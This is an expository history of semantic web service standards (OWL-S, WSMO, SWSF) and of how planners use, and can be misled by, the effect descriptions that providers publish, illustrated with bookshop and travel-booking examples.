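OWL-S stores its formulas as text in a language of the provider's choice. WSMO's designers thought this freedom made it harder for services to work together, and objected that DRS had no formal semantics and that KIF was not compatible with the web. They wrote their own language instead, the Web Service Modeling Language (WSML). De Bruijn, Fensel and colleagues (2005), in *Web Service Modeling Language (WSML)*, base it on description logic (the family of restricted logics behind OWL), first-order logic, and logic programming, in which a program derives conclusions from if-then rules. WSML has five variants:

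- WSML-Core contains only what description logic and simple rules have in common.
- WSML-DL is equivalent to OWL DL.
- WSML-Flight and WSML-Rule are rule languages that existing database and logic programming engines can run efficiently.
- WSML-Full allows the full freedom of first-order logic.

Providers could choose a WSML variant with just enough expressive power for their descriptions, which keeps reasoning manageable. But this brings back some of the problem that WSMO's designers saw in OWL-S, because a client with software for WSML-DL may be unable to process a capability written in WSML-Rule. WSML-Core, the variant they share, is the least expressive. The designers conceded that OWL-S was "clearly more mature in certain aspects", including the link to actual messages.

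### Sharifi and Bayram's evaluation

The most detailed outside criticism of WSMO came around 2016, years after work on it had stopped. *A critical evaluation of Web Service Modeling Ontology and Web Service Modeling*, by Sharifi and Bayram, draws on the documentation of WSMO and WSML and on their own attempts to use them, including to describe banking transactions. They credit WSMO with trying to cover every aspect of semantic web services and accept its basic approach of matching goals to services through conditions, but they consider the size and complexity of the two specifications a major weakness. They were experienced users planning a language of their own, and they offer no measurements to support this judgment.

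Other objections are easier to verify. The most important one for effects is that WSMO attaches conditions to the service as a whole rather than to its individual operations. The software that runs a choreography calls an operation when data of the right type is available, without checking any logical condition. If two operations take the same data, it may call the wrong one. For example, confirming a reservation and canceling it might both need only a reservation number. Sharifi and Bayram conclude that even after a successful match, nobody can prove that running the service will achieve the goal.

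In the primer, for example, Book Ticket's capability includes the charge, but none of the three rules in its choreography mentions the card's balance. A client therefore can't determine from those rules which message causes the charge, or how late it can still back out. OWL-S handles this better because a provider can attach an effect to an atomic process, which normally corresponds to one WSDL operation.

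Sharifi and Bayram also call the limit of one capability per service "a severe restriction". De Bruijn and colleagues unintentionally illustrate this when they note that people can use Amazon both to buy a book and to look up its ISBN. One capability would have to describe both uses, even though only the purchase costs money.

They also complained that there was no way to report errors, and that a choreography runs until no more rules apply instead of stopping when the goal is met. WSML-Full had no agreed semantics, so they could not see how software would process it. They found writing a service description from scratch "a very formidable task" and proposed a public hierarchy of generic descriptions, so that a provider could declare which one its service implements.

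Roman, Kopecký and colleagues, including several of WSMO's original authors, had already moved toward a simpler approach. In 2015 they described OWL-S and WSMO as "semantics-first", because both keep the semantic description conceptually independent of the technical one and use a separate mechanism to connect them. Their alternative was WSMO-Lite, a lighter framework for annotating services. Sharifi and Bayram credit it with solving two of the problems they found in WSMO, by providing preconditions and postconditions for individual operations and a way to deal with errors.

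## What it means when a description omits an effect

Suppose an online bookshop publishes a formal description of its purchase service with two effects: the service charges the customer's card $30, and the customer receives the book. Both statements are true, but the description omits that each purchase also signs the customer up for a reading club at $8 a month. A reader could call the description incomplete, false because the purchase does more than it states, or acceptable because neither OWL-S nor WSMO obliges a provider to list every effect. The answer depends on how a program treats a missing effect, and semantic web services inherited opposite conventions on this from OWL and from planning.

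### Open-world and closed-world readings

In OWL, a missing statement means that the matter is unknown. If a hotel's file does not mention a pool, an OWL reasoner draws no conclusion about whether the hotel has one. This open-world reading suits the web because someone may have published the missing fact elsewhere. W3C's report on a June 2005 workshop in Innsbruck describes semantic web technology as "fundamentally open-world". One participant, Sheth, considered it impossible to describe real-world objects completely. Another, Hull, said that people may want incomplete descriptions for publishing and discovery.

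Under the closed-world reading, anything the description omits is false. Most people read a train timetable this way. If it lists no train at 9:15, they assume there isn't one.

On the open-world reading, the bookshop's description is true but incomplete, and a client should conclude only that the purchase may or may not start a subscription. On the closed-world reading, the client would wrongly conclude that it does not. OWL-S did not specify which reading applies to effects. Since OWL reasoners ignore its effect formulas, whoever writes the software that interprets them must choose. If that software is a planner, it already has its own convention.

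### The frame problem and the ramification problem

A planner treats an action as changing only the facts in its list of effects. Without this assumption, it could hardly plan. For example, after a customer buys a book, it could not infer that the customer still had a hotel room or a valid passport.

The frame problem is the difficulty of expressing everything an action leaves unchanged without writing it out fact by fact. With 50 services and 1,000 facts, a complete list could run to nearly 50,000 statements, almost all of them trivial. Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 needs only one formula for each fact. For the subscription, with *a* as the action, it looks like this:

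Subscribed(after) ↔ Starts(a) ∨ (Subscribed(before) ∧ ¬Cancels(a))

In words, the customer has a subscription after the action if and only if the action starts one, or the customer already had one and the action does not cancel it. The program fills in "Starts" and "Cancels" from the services' descriptions. The bookshop's purchase is on neither list, so the planner falsely concludes that a customer who had no subscription before the purchase has none afterwards, rather than treating the subscription as unknown. The formula is correct only if the descriptions cover every action that starts or cancels a subscription, and the logic gives the program no way to check that they do.

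The ramification problem concerns indirect effects. Suppose the bookshop does disclose the subscription but not the monthly fee, and a shared ontology contains the rule that every subscriber owes a fee. A program could derive the fee from the rule. But if it assumes that unmentioned facts stay the same, it will conclude that the customer still owes nothing, which contradicts the rule. The program must distinguish the facts it should hold constant from those it should derive again from other facts.

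Asking providers to list all indirect effects would not solve this. If the fee overdraws the customer's account, the bank may add its own charge, and the bookshop can't know the bank's rules. But the bookshop starts the subscription directly and knows about it, so it can't excuse the omission by calling the subscription a ramification.

### Baader and colleagues' action formalism

Baader, Lutz and colleagues (2005), in *Integrating Description Logics and Action Formalisms*, looked for a middle way between two kinds of logic for reasoning about actions. Full first-order logic is very expressive, but no program can decide every question posed in it. Propositional logic, which has only simple true-or-false statements, avoids that problem but can express much less. They used description logics, as OWL does, and defined an action by three lists:

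- Preconditions, as in a planning operator.
- Conditional postconditions of the form φ/ψ. If φ is true before the action, ψ is true afterwards.
- Occlusions, which are facts that the action may change in any way.

Everything outside the last two lists stays as it was. The formalism thus combines both conventions. If a program doesn't know whether the customer already has a subscription, it allows for both possibilities, as OWL would, but it treats the purchase as not changing the subscription in either case.

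Instead of declaring or omitting an effect, a provider can list it as an occlusion. If the bookshop signs up only some customers, it could list the subscription this way, and the program would then treat the customer's status after the purchase as unknown. But the bookshop has to name the subscription. If it lists nothing, the program still treats the status as unchanged.

Baader and colleagues handle some indirect effects through definitions. In their example, a customer opens a bank account in the UK and then applies for child benefit, which requires a bank account. Under the first action's postconditions, the customer holds an account with a credit card if they have a letter from an employer, and an account without a credit card otherwise. The effect "the customer has a bank account" is not listed as a postcondition, but it follows from a separate definition that makes both of these bank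 accounts. A program can therefore infer that the customer may apply, even if it has no information about whether the letter exists.

This works because the definitions are not circular, so the basic facts determine everything defined in terms of them. Baader and colleagues exclude circular definitions and general one-way rules, which would include "every subscriber owes a fee". In their example of what can go wrong, the ontology defines a dog as anything with a parent that is a dog. If an action turns some other animal into a cat, the program can no longer conclude that the dog is still a dog, because the assumption of no change covers only basic facts and "dog" is now a defined term.

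The amount of computation needed depends on the description logic. Baader and colleagues analyze executability, which means checking whether each action's preconditions will hold when its turn comes, and projection, which means checking whether a given statement will be true at the end. Each task can be converted into the other efficiently. In the basic logic, which has "and", "or", "not", "some" and "all", both are PSPACE-complete, so they need only polynomial memory, though the known methods can take exponential time. Adding the ability to count does not change this. Adding inverse relations, such as "is sold by" as the inverse of "sells", makes the tasks EXPTIME-complete. Adding counting and inverse relations together makes them co-NEXPTIME-complete, which is probably harder still. These are worst-case results, and they match the complexity of ordinary reasoning in the same logics when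 extended to refer to individuals by name.

The restrictions on effects cause more difficulty, because a postcondition can make only a basic fact true or false. If providers could write arbitrary formulas there, such as "the customer has a subscription or a store credit", the program would have to check many ways of making the formula true. Under the standard interpretation that Baader and colleagues examine, no program could then decide every case. Gu and Soutchanski also object that the formalism represents services outside the logic instead of as terms within it, which may complicate other reasoning tasks.

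None of this helps the bookshop's customer, because a correct projection program would infer that a customer with no subscription before the purchase will have none after it. In *Integrating Description Logics and Action Formalisms for Reasoning about Web Services*, a longer report on the same work, Baader, Milicic and colleagues (2005) name service discovery and composition as the uses for these tasks. Deciding whether to permit a call would require more accurate postconditions than these uses do.

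### The Semantic Web Services Framework

The Semantic Web Services Framework (SWSF) reached W3C in September 2005, a few months after WSMO. Its twelve authors included Martin and McIlraith from OWL-S and Kifer from WSMO. They used full first-order logic, accepting the drawback that Baader and colleagues had tried to avoid. *Semantic Web Services Ontology (SWSO)* (Battle, Bernstein and colleagues, 2005) builds on the Process Specification Language, an ISO standard originally meant for sharing descriptions of manufacturing processes. One of that language's principles is that a fact can change only when some activity occurs. This rules out changes without a cause, but it doesn't determine which activity changes which fact.

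Their worked example is a process called simple_buy_book, whose "sole effect", according to the text, is to debit the client's account if the book is in stock. The effect formula states that if a purchase occurs and the book was in stock beforehand, the account is debited afterwards. This one-way implication guarantees the debit but does not rule out other effects, such as a subscription, so the formula does not express the word "sole". The example also has the opposite gap to the bookshop's, because neither the prose nor the formula includes the client getting a book. A planner searching for a way to obtain a book would therefore not select simple_buy_book.

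Battle and colleagues expected developers to write specialized programs for discovery, composition and verification, and did not expect anyone to run a general theorem prover on these formulas. They intended the logic as a definition against which to prove such programs correct. They expected providers to fill in a shorter form, which a person or a program would translate into the formulas. An error in the example suggests why they did not expect providers to write the formulas by hand. One formula for the out-of-stock case lacks a "not", so a book that is in stock also meets the condition for rejecting the order.

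SWSF also has a rule language, which W3C's specification presents as the one for describing actual services, while first-order logic serves mainly to define the ontology. According to W3C's *Semantic Web Services Framework (SWSF) Overview*, translating the first-order axioms into rules meant an "unavoidable weakening" of some of them. The translation also changes what a missing effect means, because the rule version relies on logic programming, where a program normally treats a statement it cannot derive as false. A client that asked whether the purchase starts a subscription would get no answer from the first-order version and probably a "no" from the rule version.

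### Why OWL-S let providers advertise selectively

In OWL-S, a provider could leave an effect out of the profile, the process model or both, since the two need not agree. Martin and colleagues called choosing what to put in the profile "quite a tricky process". They wrote that the profile would ideally repeat every input, output, precondition and effect of the process model, to avoid misrepresenting the service. They didn't require this, partly because some entries may be too general to help describe the service, and partly because the best selection also depends on how the registry matches requests with providers.

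Their other reason was commercial. A profile advertises what the provider wants people to use the service for. One of their examples is a bookseller whose service lets clients browse the catalog and buy books. Advertising both functions would attract clients that only want to browse, so the bookseller can advertise only the sale, and those clients will choose another service. This omission serves a legitimate interest of the bookseller and doesn't harm buyers.

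Martin and colleagues also expected people to notice a serious mismatch between a service and its description. In their example, a travel agent that published a bookseller's process model would attract neither travelers nor readers. The risk of losing customers this way discourages providers from promising something they don't deliver, but not from leaving an effect out of the description. In the reading-club example, the purchase goes through as advertised, and the bookshop earns $8 a month from the effect it didn't mention.

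A careful client could examine the process model before calling the service, and Martin and colleagues list more thorough analysis of the service among the model's uses. But Results are optional, and a service need not have a process model. Martin and colleagues deliberately allowed these omissions because they thought a partial description could be useful. Battle and colleagues took the same position in SWSF. They let a provider attach effects to a service as a whole, for use in discovery, and considered it desirable but not mandatory that these match the effects of the individual steps.

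A client can also miss an effect that nobody meant to hide. *SWSF Application Scenarios* (Battle, Bernstein and colleagues, 2005) describes a fictional bookseller, Acme, whose search process has no side effects. When a customer sends a search request, Acme returns the result, and if the search finds exactly one book, Acme also reserves a copy for the customer so that it can quote a shipping date. The reservation takes the copy out of the available stock. Each process has an accurate description, but a client that read only the one for searching would wrongly conclude that a search request changes nothing. A price-comparison program that looked up thousands of books by ISBN could reserve a copy of each. The paper gives the reservation's effect only as a comment, so a program cannot interpret it, though a person can.

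### Selecting a service and approving a call

Clients use effect descriptions for two purposes. They select a service that will achieve a goal, and they decide whether a particular call may go ahead. The second use makes a demand that the first does not:

1. To select a service, a client needs the stated effects to occur and to achieve its goal.
2. An extra, unstated effect does not normally prevent the stated ones from occurring.
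3. To approve a call, a client needs every serious effect of the call to be among the stated ones.
4. A provider can state only true effects and still leave out a serious one.

A description can therefore be good enough for selecting a service but not for approving a call to it. A client can use the bookshop's description to find the right service for buying the book, but if it approves the call on the same information, it will agree to a $30 charge and get a subscription as well. Checking the stated effects more carefully would not reveal the subscription, because those effects are all correct.

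Premise 1 assumes a positive goal. If the customer wants the book "without any further commitment", even selecting a service requires knowing that its description omits nothing serious. Requests in the semantic web services literature were mostly positive, such as a request for a ticket from Innsbruck to Venice. In their scenario for buying a book from Amazon, Battle and colleagues have the client's software find the seller, search the catalog, fill the cart and go to the checkout, but they assume that the customer, who can see the checkout page, gives the final go-ahead. The description therefore has to support the selection but not the approval.

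Premise 2 arguably fails when a client combines several services. Suppose the customer's card has $50 available, and the planner intends to spend $30 on the book and then $20 on a train ticket. If the reading club takes its first $8 on the same day, only $12 is left and the ticket purchase fails. Planners therefore also depend on complete descriptions, as Reiter's formula implies. At the Innsbruck workshop, Hull himself asked what side effects an action has on the world, and W3C's report calls these effects critical for services with real-world consequences.

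The objection is correct, so the important division isn't simply between planning and approval. Planning a sequence tolerates fewer omissions than choosing a single service for a positive goal, but even then a planner needs completeness only for facts on which the goal or a later step depends. If the club takes its first payment next month, the train ticket purchase goes through and the plan succeeds, but the customer still has a subscription that nobody approved. A planner can also detect a failed step and may be able to try another route, whereas an unwanted subscription may go unnoticed until the customer reads a bank statement.

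Planners also gave providers little practical reason to describe every effect. The workshop report notes that most systems of the time made very little real use of preconditions and effects, and that many combined services by matching the outputs of one to the inputs of the next. Such a system works equally well whether or not the bookshop's description mentions its reading club.

A client that has to approve calls could follow the open-world reading and treat every unlisted serious effect as possible, much as MCP's default values do for a tool without labels. This is safe, but the client would have to ask a person about almost every call, including harmless ones. Alternatively, the provider could supply a complete description, which lists every effect of the kinds it covers, so that a missing entry means no such effect. No description can cover every kind of effect, since even a search uses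 electricity and may leave an entry in a log, but a bookshop could declare that its description includes every charge and every continuing obligation for the customer. WSDL's "safe" mark is a small declaration of this kind, because it excludes all commitments at once. A provider could still lie, but if the bookshop had made such a declaration, leaving out the reading club would make its description false even on the open-world reading.

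## Planning a sequence of services from their stated effects

Semantic web services needed effect descriptions most for composition, which means combining several services to meet a goal that no single service can meet. To find a combination, the client converts each service description into a planning operator and searches for a sequence of operators that achieves the goal.

### From a service description to an operator

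The most explicit conversion rules are in *HTN Planning for Web Service Composition Using SHOP2* (2004), in which Sirin, Parsia and colleagues at the University of Maryland translated OWL-S into the input format of SHOP2, a planner from the same university. For an atomic process that changes something, the translation is almost mechanical. The inputs become the operator's parameters, the preconditions carry over, and the translator sorts the effects into an "add list" and a "delete list" of facts.

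To see how a planner chains such operators, suppose a traveler in Boston has $500 for a conference in Chicago on May 3. Her goal is to have a hotel room there and a transfer to it from the airport. Four fictional services are available:

- FindFlights takes two cities and a date, and returns flights with their fares. It changes nothing.
- BookFlight requires a free seat and enough money for the fare. Afterwards the traveler has the seat and arrives on May 3, the seat is no longer free, and her budget is lower by the fare.
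- BookHotel requires that she arrives on May 3, that a room is free, and that she has $200. Afterwards she has the room, the room is no longer free, and her budget is $200 lower.
- BookShuttle requires a flight, a hotel room and $30. Afterwards she has a transfer, and her budget is $30 lower.

The planner calls FindFlights, which returns a nonstop flight for $320 and a flight via Detroit for $260. The planner then works backward from the goal. Only BookShuttle provides a transfer, and it requires a flight and a room. Only BookHotel provides a room, and it requires an arrival on May 3, which only BookFlight provides. The order must therefore be flight, hotel, shuttle.

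This reasoning doesn't settle which flight to take, since both reach Chicago in time. The planner has to try them out by simulating the sequence from the start. If it picks the nonstop flight, the budget falls to $180 and the hotel's precondition of $200 is false. The planner discards the simulated purchase, goes back to $500 and tries the flight via Detroit:

| Step | Facts added | Facts deleted | Budget |
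|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | $500 |
| BookFlight (via Detroit) | She has a seat; she arrives on May 3 | The seat is free | $240 |
| BookHotel | She has a room | The room is free | $40 |
| BookShuttle | She has a transfer | None | $10 |

The planner leaves all other facts unchanged, which is its usual convention for the frame problem. The final state contains the room and the transfer, so the planner returns the three bookings as its plan, at a total cost of $490, without a programmer having to connect the airline to the hotel.

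### Searching for a plan or following a procedure

Drew McDermott's planner, described in *Estimated-Regression Planning for Interactions with Web Services* (2002), also combined backward and forward reasoning. It worked backward from the goal to estimate how difficult the goal still was from a given state, then used the estimate to guide a forward search. Its input was a goal and a set of services in an extended version of PDDL, the planning notation. McDermott thought this kind of planner suited web services because it could easily drop the usual assumption of complete knowledge. It could represent information that was missing but could be obtained by sending a message.

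McDermott had built only a preliminary implementation and was still testing it. A year later, in his introduction to a W3C mailing list, he was still listing what classical planning lacked for this purpose: the ability to combine ready-made plans with steps the planner worked out itself, represent what it didn't know, consider alternative contingencies, and avoid planning too far ahead. *Bringing Semantics to Web Services*, a survey by Martin, Paolucci, McDermott and colleagues, describes what appears to be McDermott's planner as at a very early stage. In principle it could put together a new plan, but it had no way of dealing with unpredictable results.

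Other groups did not ask the planner to invent the sequence. McIlraith and Son (2002), in *Adapting Golog for Composition of Semantic Web Services*, observed that people all arrange travel in roughly the same way. The difficulty is choosing services and options that suit a particular person. They proposed giving users a shared set of general procedures, which a program would then customize. They wrote the procedures in Golog, a logic programming language that lets programmers leave choices open. Their travel procedure booked either a return flight with a rental car at the destination or a rental car from home, and also covered the hotel, an email with the itinerary and an expense claim.

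The program's input was a procedure, a logical theory of the available services, and the user's constraints. Its output was a sequence of service calls. McIlraith and Son added the constraints through a second condition on every action *a* in a situation *s*:

Legal(a, s) ≡ Poss(a, s) ∧ Desirable(a, s)

In words, the program may choose an action only if it is possible, meaning that its preconditions hold, and also desirable for this user. In their example, a user called Marielle wants to fly only if the drive would take more than three hours, and must not be away on dates when she has to be home. The second constraint is about a state of affairs and mentions no service. The program uses the services' effects to convert it into a condition on buying a ticket from *o* to *d* on date *dt*:

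Desirable(buyAirTicket(o, d, dt)) ≡ DriveTime(o, d) > 3 ∧ (d = home ∨ ¬MustBeHome(dt))

Buying a ticket to anywhere but home means Marielle will be away on that date, so the program rules out such purchases when she has to be home. It uses effects to block calls with unwanted consequences as well as to find calls with wanted ones. If a tour operator's description left out that the buyer will be away, the program would let Marielle buy the tour even when she has to be home, because it relies on the description to know the effects.

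A fixed procedure can also get stuck. If the procedure is to buy a ticket and then register for the conference, and the ticket takes the user's card over its limit, the registration fails. McIlraith and Son therefore added an "order" construct, which lets the program search for a sequence of extra actions between two steps, such as paying off part of the card balance, that makes the next step's precondition true. They advised using the construct with discretion because this search was undirected and could be slow.

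They also defined two properties that make a procedure safe for other people to reuse. A procedure is "knowledge self-sufficient" if the program running it will always have the information it needs to choose the next step, and "physically self-sufficient" if it can also be completed in at least one way. For procedures without unlimited loops, a theorem prover can check both properties in advance.

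McIlraith and Son's program took information from live websites, including driving times from Yahoo. Because no commercial site had semantic markup, McIlraith and Son used separate software to extract the data from web pages and wrote most of the logical theory by hand. The program made no purchases, "for obvious practical (and financial!) reasons". They tested the travel procedure with different tasks and constraints and found it easy to adapt, but reported no timings.

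The Maryland group's planner, SHOP2, uses hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. It takes as part of its input "methods", which are recipes for splitting a task into smaller tasks, and applies them until only operators remain. Sirin and colleagues translated OWL-S composite processes into methods and atomic processes into operators. SHOP2 plans the steps in the order the client will execute them, so it always has the simulated state at the current step and can call outside programs to check a precondition. The output is again a sequence of calls. Sirin and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, SHOP2 finds the same sequences that the situation calculus semantics of OWL-S permits.

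Wu, Sirin and colleagues took the test case in *Automatic Web Services Composition Using SHOP2* from the 2001 *Scientific American* article. A mother needs a prescription, two diagnostic tests and a follow-up appointment, and her children Bill and Joan would like the two tests close together so that only one of them has to drive, and only once. The researchers ran several versions of this problem. In the hardest, no nearby centers had appointments close together, so both children had to drive on separate days. They reported that SHOP2 "easily" found the best solution each time, but gave no planning times. They suspected that Golog would be less efficient than an HTN planner but measured neither.

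Only some of the services in this test were real. None of the real ones had OWL-S descriptions, so Sirin and colleagues wrote them, and they also had to write the WSDL file for an online pharmacy. They simulated services for tasks such as making a doctor's appointment, since a demonstration could not book a real one each time it ran. They wrote the preconditions directly in SHOP2's format because OWL-S still had no concrete syntax for them.

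OWLS-XPlan, which Matthias Klusch and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence presented in 2005, combined the two approaches. It converted OWL-S 1.1 descriptions and a goal into PDDL and gave them to a planner that had both a general heuristic search and HTN methods. It also had a replanning component.

This is weak evidence that a client could combine unfamiliar services on the open web. The Golog and SHOP2 researchers tested their systems on a few scenarios and wrote the descriptions themselves, so the terms were bound to match. These systems also relied less on effects than the Chicago example did. Whoever wrote the procedure had already decided which bookings to make and in what order, and the program used effects mainly to check that later steps would still be possible. Sirin and colleagues considered their method closer to specializing existing procedures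 than to writing new ones. In *Bringing Semantics to Web Services*, Martin and colleagues claimed success only "under controlled conditions" in composing services that change the world, although they believed that composition on a broad scale was well within reach.

### Calling some services and simulating others

In the Chicago example, the planner called FindFlights but only simulated the bookings. *Semantic Web Services* (McIlraith, Son and Zeng, 2001) had already drawn this distinction at the start of the field, between information-providing services, such as flight information providers and temperature sensors, and world-altering services, such as flight-booking programs and the controllers of those sensors.

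A planner has to call information-providing services early because it starts out knowing little. Without FindFlights, it would have to prepare a separate plan for every possible combination of flights and fares. One call returns the two actual fares, so it can plan with those instead. The planner only simulates world-altering services while planning, because it works by trial and error. It could undo the simulated purchase of the nonstop flight, but a real purchase might have left the traveler with $180 and no place to stay.

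McIlraith and Son used what they called "middle-ground" execution, in which the program gathered information as it planned and simulated every other action. A purely online program executes each action as soon as it chooses it, so it cannot backtrack. A purely offline program executes nothing until it has a plan for every possible answer to its queries, which makes the search much larger. They compared their approach to the way people look up flight schedules on the web and work through the purchases in their heads before buying anything. They noted that the program could also show a person the finished sequence of world-altering calls for approval.

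The distinction between information-providing and world-altering services is already a yes-or-no consequence label. It states whether a call changes anything, and software uses it to decide whether to make the call immediately. OWL-S had no such label, so the Maryland group derived one from the rest of the description. Their translator treated an atomic process with outputs and no effects as information-providing, and SHOP2 called it during planning. It treated a process with effects and no outputs as world-altering, and SHOP2 only simulated it. Wu, Parsia and colleagues wrote in *Automating DAML-S Web Services Composition Using SHOP2* that, "for obvious reasons", the planner would never execute world-altering services at planning time.

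The planner could therefore make a real call to any service whose description listed no effects. Under this closed-world reading, an omission can cause harm during planning as well as produce a bad plan. Suppose that FindFlights holds a seat after every search and charges $5 for the hold, but its description includes only the list of flights. The planner would treat the service as harmless. If the planner compared ten dates for a traveler with a flexible schedule, it would spend $50 of her budget and hold ten seats before she had seen a plan.

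She would not find these charges in the plan either, because SHOP2 treated information-providing calls as "book-keeping" and left them out of the final sequence. Users of the Maryland system could inspect the plan and reject it, but by then the planner had already made the mislabeled calls. The system stored each reply to avoid repeating a call with the same inputs, which would limit the charges from repeated searches for one date but not from searches for ten different dates.

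The opposite mistake is less serious. If a provider listed a nonexistent effect for a harmless flight search, the planner would only simulate the search and never receive the fares. It would probably find no plan, or a worse one, and the traveler would lose time but no money. A client unsure of a label should therefore treat the service as world-altering, even though this makes planning harder.

Sirin and colleagues considered letting the SHOP2 planner skip the preconditions of information-providing services, since a failed call to a typical public service has no adverse consequences. They would still have checked preconditions before calls that were expensive or harmful. But the planner could make this exception only if the service's description included the expense or harm.

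Their rule also excluded every process with both outputs and effects, which covers most purchases. It would exclude the credit card service from the OWL-S draft, which returns a confirmation number and charges the card. Wu and colleagues replied that one can always divide such a service into parts that either provide information or change the world. A website with a catalog and a checkout can be divided this way, but the credit card service cannot, because the confirmation number does not exist until the purchase has taken place.

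By 2004 the group acknowledged this limitation. Sirin and colleagues wrote that a world-altering service might return information the client needs for its next decision, but that the planner still should not execute it during planning. For instance, if the shuttle company in Chicago required an airline booking reference, the planner could not know it in advance. They suggested future work on conditional plans, which contain different steps for different replies.

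### When a seat is sold before the client books it

FindFlights returns the seats that are free at the time of the search, and the planner assumes they will still be free when the client executes the plan. McIlraith and Son made this explicit in their "invocation and reasonable persistence" assumption. It requires that the program can call every information-providing service from the start, and that the facts it bases its decisions on don't change afterwards, whether through its own actions or someone else's. They thought this reasonable for flight schedules and store merchandise, but not for stock prices.

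They proved that, under this assumption and with accurate information, a client that makes all the information-gathering calls before any purchases reaches the same final state as one that mixes them in the order of the plan. The proof does not apply if another customer buys the last seat via Detroit in the meantime. Wu and colleagues conceded the same limitation for a book that is in stock during planning but may be gone when the client tries to buy it.

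The assumption can fail even when nobody else interferes. Sirin and colleagues describe a planner that queries a hospital for free appointments and simulates booking one for a test. Because the booking is only simulated, a repeated query still lists that appointment as free, and the planner could schedule a second test at the same time. To prevent this, they let the planner call each information-providing service only once for the same inputs, and did not let new information overwrite facts that the planner had changed. They also had to assume that no two services return the same information. These rules keep the plan internally consistent, but the stored replies become more outdated the longer planning takes.

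McIlraith and Son suggested that where the assumption was at risk, the client monitor execution by repeating the information-gathering calls to verify that the important facts had not changed. In the Chicago example, it would search for flights again just before booking. This leaves less time for the seat to be sold, but another customer can still buy it between the second search and the booking. The client could prevent that only by placing a hold on the seat, which is itself an effect.

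When a step fails, the client can plan again from the current state, but how well this works depends on what it has already bought. If the flight via Detroit is sold out, the planner finds no alternative, because the nonstop flight and the hotel together cost $520, but the traveler still has her $500. If the shuttle is full, she has already spent $460 on the flight and the hotel, and the remaining $40 won't pay for a $55 taxi. The planner can change the earlier bookings only if the providers offer cancellation services and describe the refunds.

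McDermott preferred to prepare for such cases in advance. In a W3C mailing list thread from February 2004 on composition as planning, he argued that contingent planning mattered much more for web services than modeling uncertainty. If later steps depend on something the client has yet to find out, the planner should plan for every important category of answer. This multiplies the number of cases. Three bookings that can each succeed or fail have up to eight combinations of outcomes, and ten bookings have up to 1,024. Planning this way also requires knowing which outcomes are possible. According to another message in the thread, planners typically rely on the assumptions that the possible changes to the world are known and that the actions in the plan control them.

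Another option is to involve the user. *Planning and monitoring the execution of web service requests* (Lazovik, Aiello and Papazoglou, 2006) proposed an architecture that accepts a high-level request, monitors execution against predefined standard business processes, and interacts with the user to reach the goal. A traveler could then decide whether to go $15 over her budget for the taxi. But such a system is less automatic than the original vision, and someone must define the standard processes in advance.

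### When a call half succeeds

In the model, an operator's effects take place together. BookFlight either gives the traveler a seat and reduces her budget to $240, or does not run and leaves her with $500. In practice, the airline might charge the card and then fail to issue the ticket, leaving her with $240 and no seat. The plan does not include this state, and replanning from it cannot succeed because both fares exceed $240.

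An OWL-S provider could describe this outcome as an additional Result with its own output, such as "payment received, ticket pending". A contingent planner could then prepare for it, perhaps by checking the booking after an hour or requesting a refund. But providers can describe only the failures they foresee, and few companies would want to publish that they sometimes take payment without delivering.

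To replan, the client also has to know what state it is in. If the connection breaks before the airline replies, the traveler might have a seat and $240, no seat and $500, or no seat and $240. Only the first state allows the client to continue with the plan. A client that assumes the call failed and repeats it could pay twice. It would be safer to first call an information-providing service that looks up her bookings and payments, but the airline would have to offer one with an accurate label.

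### When two providers name the same effect differently

In the worked example, all the services use the same terms. Suppose instead that the airline describes the effect of BookFlight as "the passenger holds a ticket to ORD" (the code for Chicago's O'Hare airport), while the hotel requires that "the guest arrives in Chicago". A person would see the connection, but the planner would find no operator that produces an arrival and would report that the trip was impossible.

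McDermott, Burstein and Smith, in *Overcoming Ontology Mismatches in Transactions with Self-Describing Service Agents*, compared interpreting another agent's service description to a standard planning problem with added complications, including mismatched ontologies. WSMO used a mediator to translate between vocabularies. In this example, the mediator might contain the rule that a passenger who holds a ticket to ORD on May 3 arrives in Chicago on May 3. Someone has to write this rule and make sure it is true. If another airline used "holds" for an unpaid 24-hour reservation, the same rule would lead the planner to book a nonrefundable hotel for a trip that might never happen.

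Even a published ontology relating the two terms would not have helped the original SHOP2, because its built-in reasoner could not handle everything that OWL can express. Sirin and colleagues replaced that reasoner with Pellet, which is designed for OWL. This slowed planning, although the remote calls still took most of the time. They also had to exclude effects on relations that follow from other relations. For example, "the traveler has room 12" and "room 12 belongs to the traveler" are inverses, so if canceling the booking deletes one, the planner must delete the other too. Sirin and colleagues wrote that classical planning theory had not dealt with such cases thoroughly.

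A mismatch is easier to detect when it concerns an effect the client wants, because the planner finds no plan and a person can look for the reason. It is harder to detect when the effect is unwanted. Suppose the hotel has no precondition about money and describes its charge as "the guest account is debited by $200", while the planner tracks only "budget". The planner would read the description without error but subtract nothing from the budget. It would then choose the nonstop flight, because the $320 fare and the $30 shuttle total only $350, and the client would execute a plan that costs $550. This is $50 over the traveler's limit, even though the hotel's description is true and complete.

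## How many effect descriptions were published, and what became a standard

Outside the researchers' own tests, a client could combine unfamiliar services only if providers published descriptions on the open web, and there is little sign that they did. Jang (2006) was preparing a case study of semantic web services in real use and told W3C's mailing list that many Google searches had found no evidence of any.

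### What the Sousuo search engine found

Matthias Klusch, whose group built OWLS-XPlan, and Zhiguo Xing tried to measure this with Sousuo, a search engine they wrote to find service descriptions in OWL-S, WSML, WSDL-S and SAWSDL. The last two formats add annotations to ordinary WSDL files. Klusch and Xing's paper *Semantic Web Services in the Web* (2007) gave preliminary results from version 1.4 of Sousuo. Their later report, *Deployed Semantic Services for the Common User of the Web* (2008), used version 1.6 and covers searches between January 2007 and February 2008, with some gaps. Outside those gaps, they ran Sousuo on a notebook computer for 24 hours every two weeks.

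Sousuo combined four search methods. The last column of the table leaves out descriptions from research test collections, and some descriptions appear in more than one row.

| Method | How it worked | Descriptions found |
|---|---|---|
| General search | Queried Google and A9, Amazon's search engine, for typical file types | 35 |
| Crawler | Followed links outward from descriptions already in Sousuo's database | 29 |
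| Ontology search | Looked for files that used the same ontologies as known descriptions | 20 |
| Paper search | Extracted links from research papers in the CiteSeer archive | 11 |

Sousuo checked each file with a validator for its format and removed duplicates. This left 1,439 descriptions, of which 1,374 belonged to OWLS-TC and SWS-TC, two collections for testing search programs. The other 65, about 4.5 percent, came from elsewhere. A final run in December found 67 such descriptions.

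OWL-S was the most common format among the 65 descriptions. Despite all the European funding for WSMO, there were fewer WSML descriptions than WSDL-S and SAWSDL ones combined, so at most 21. Only 8 percent (about five) were on .com addresses, compared with 28 percent on .org and 15 percent on .edu. Travel and business were the most common subjects.

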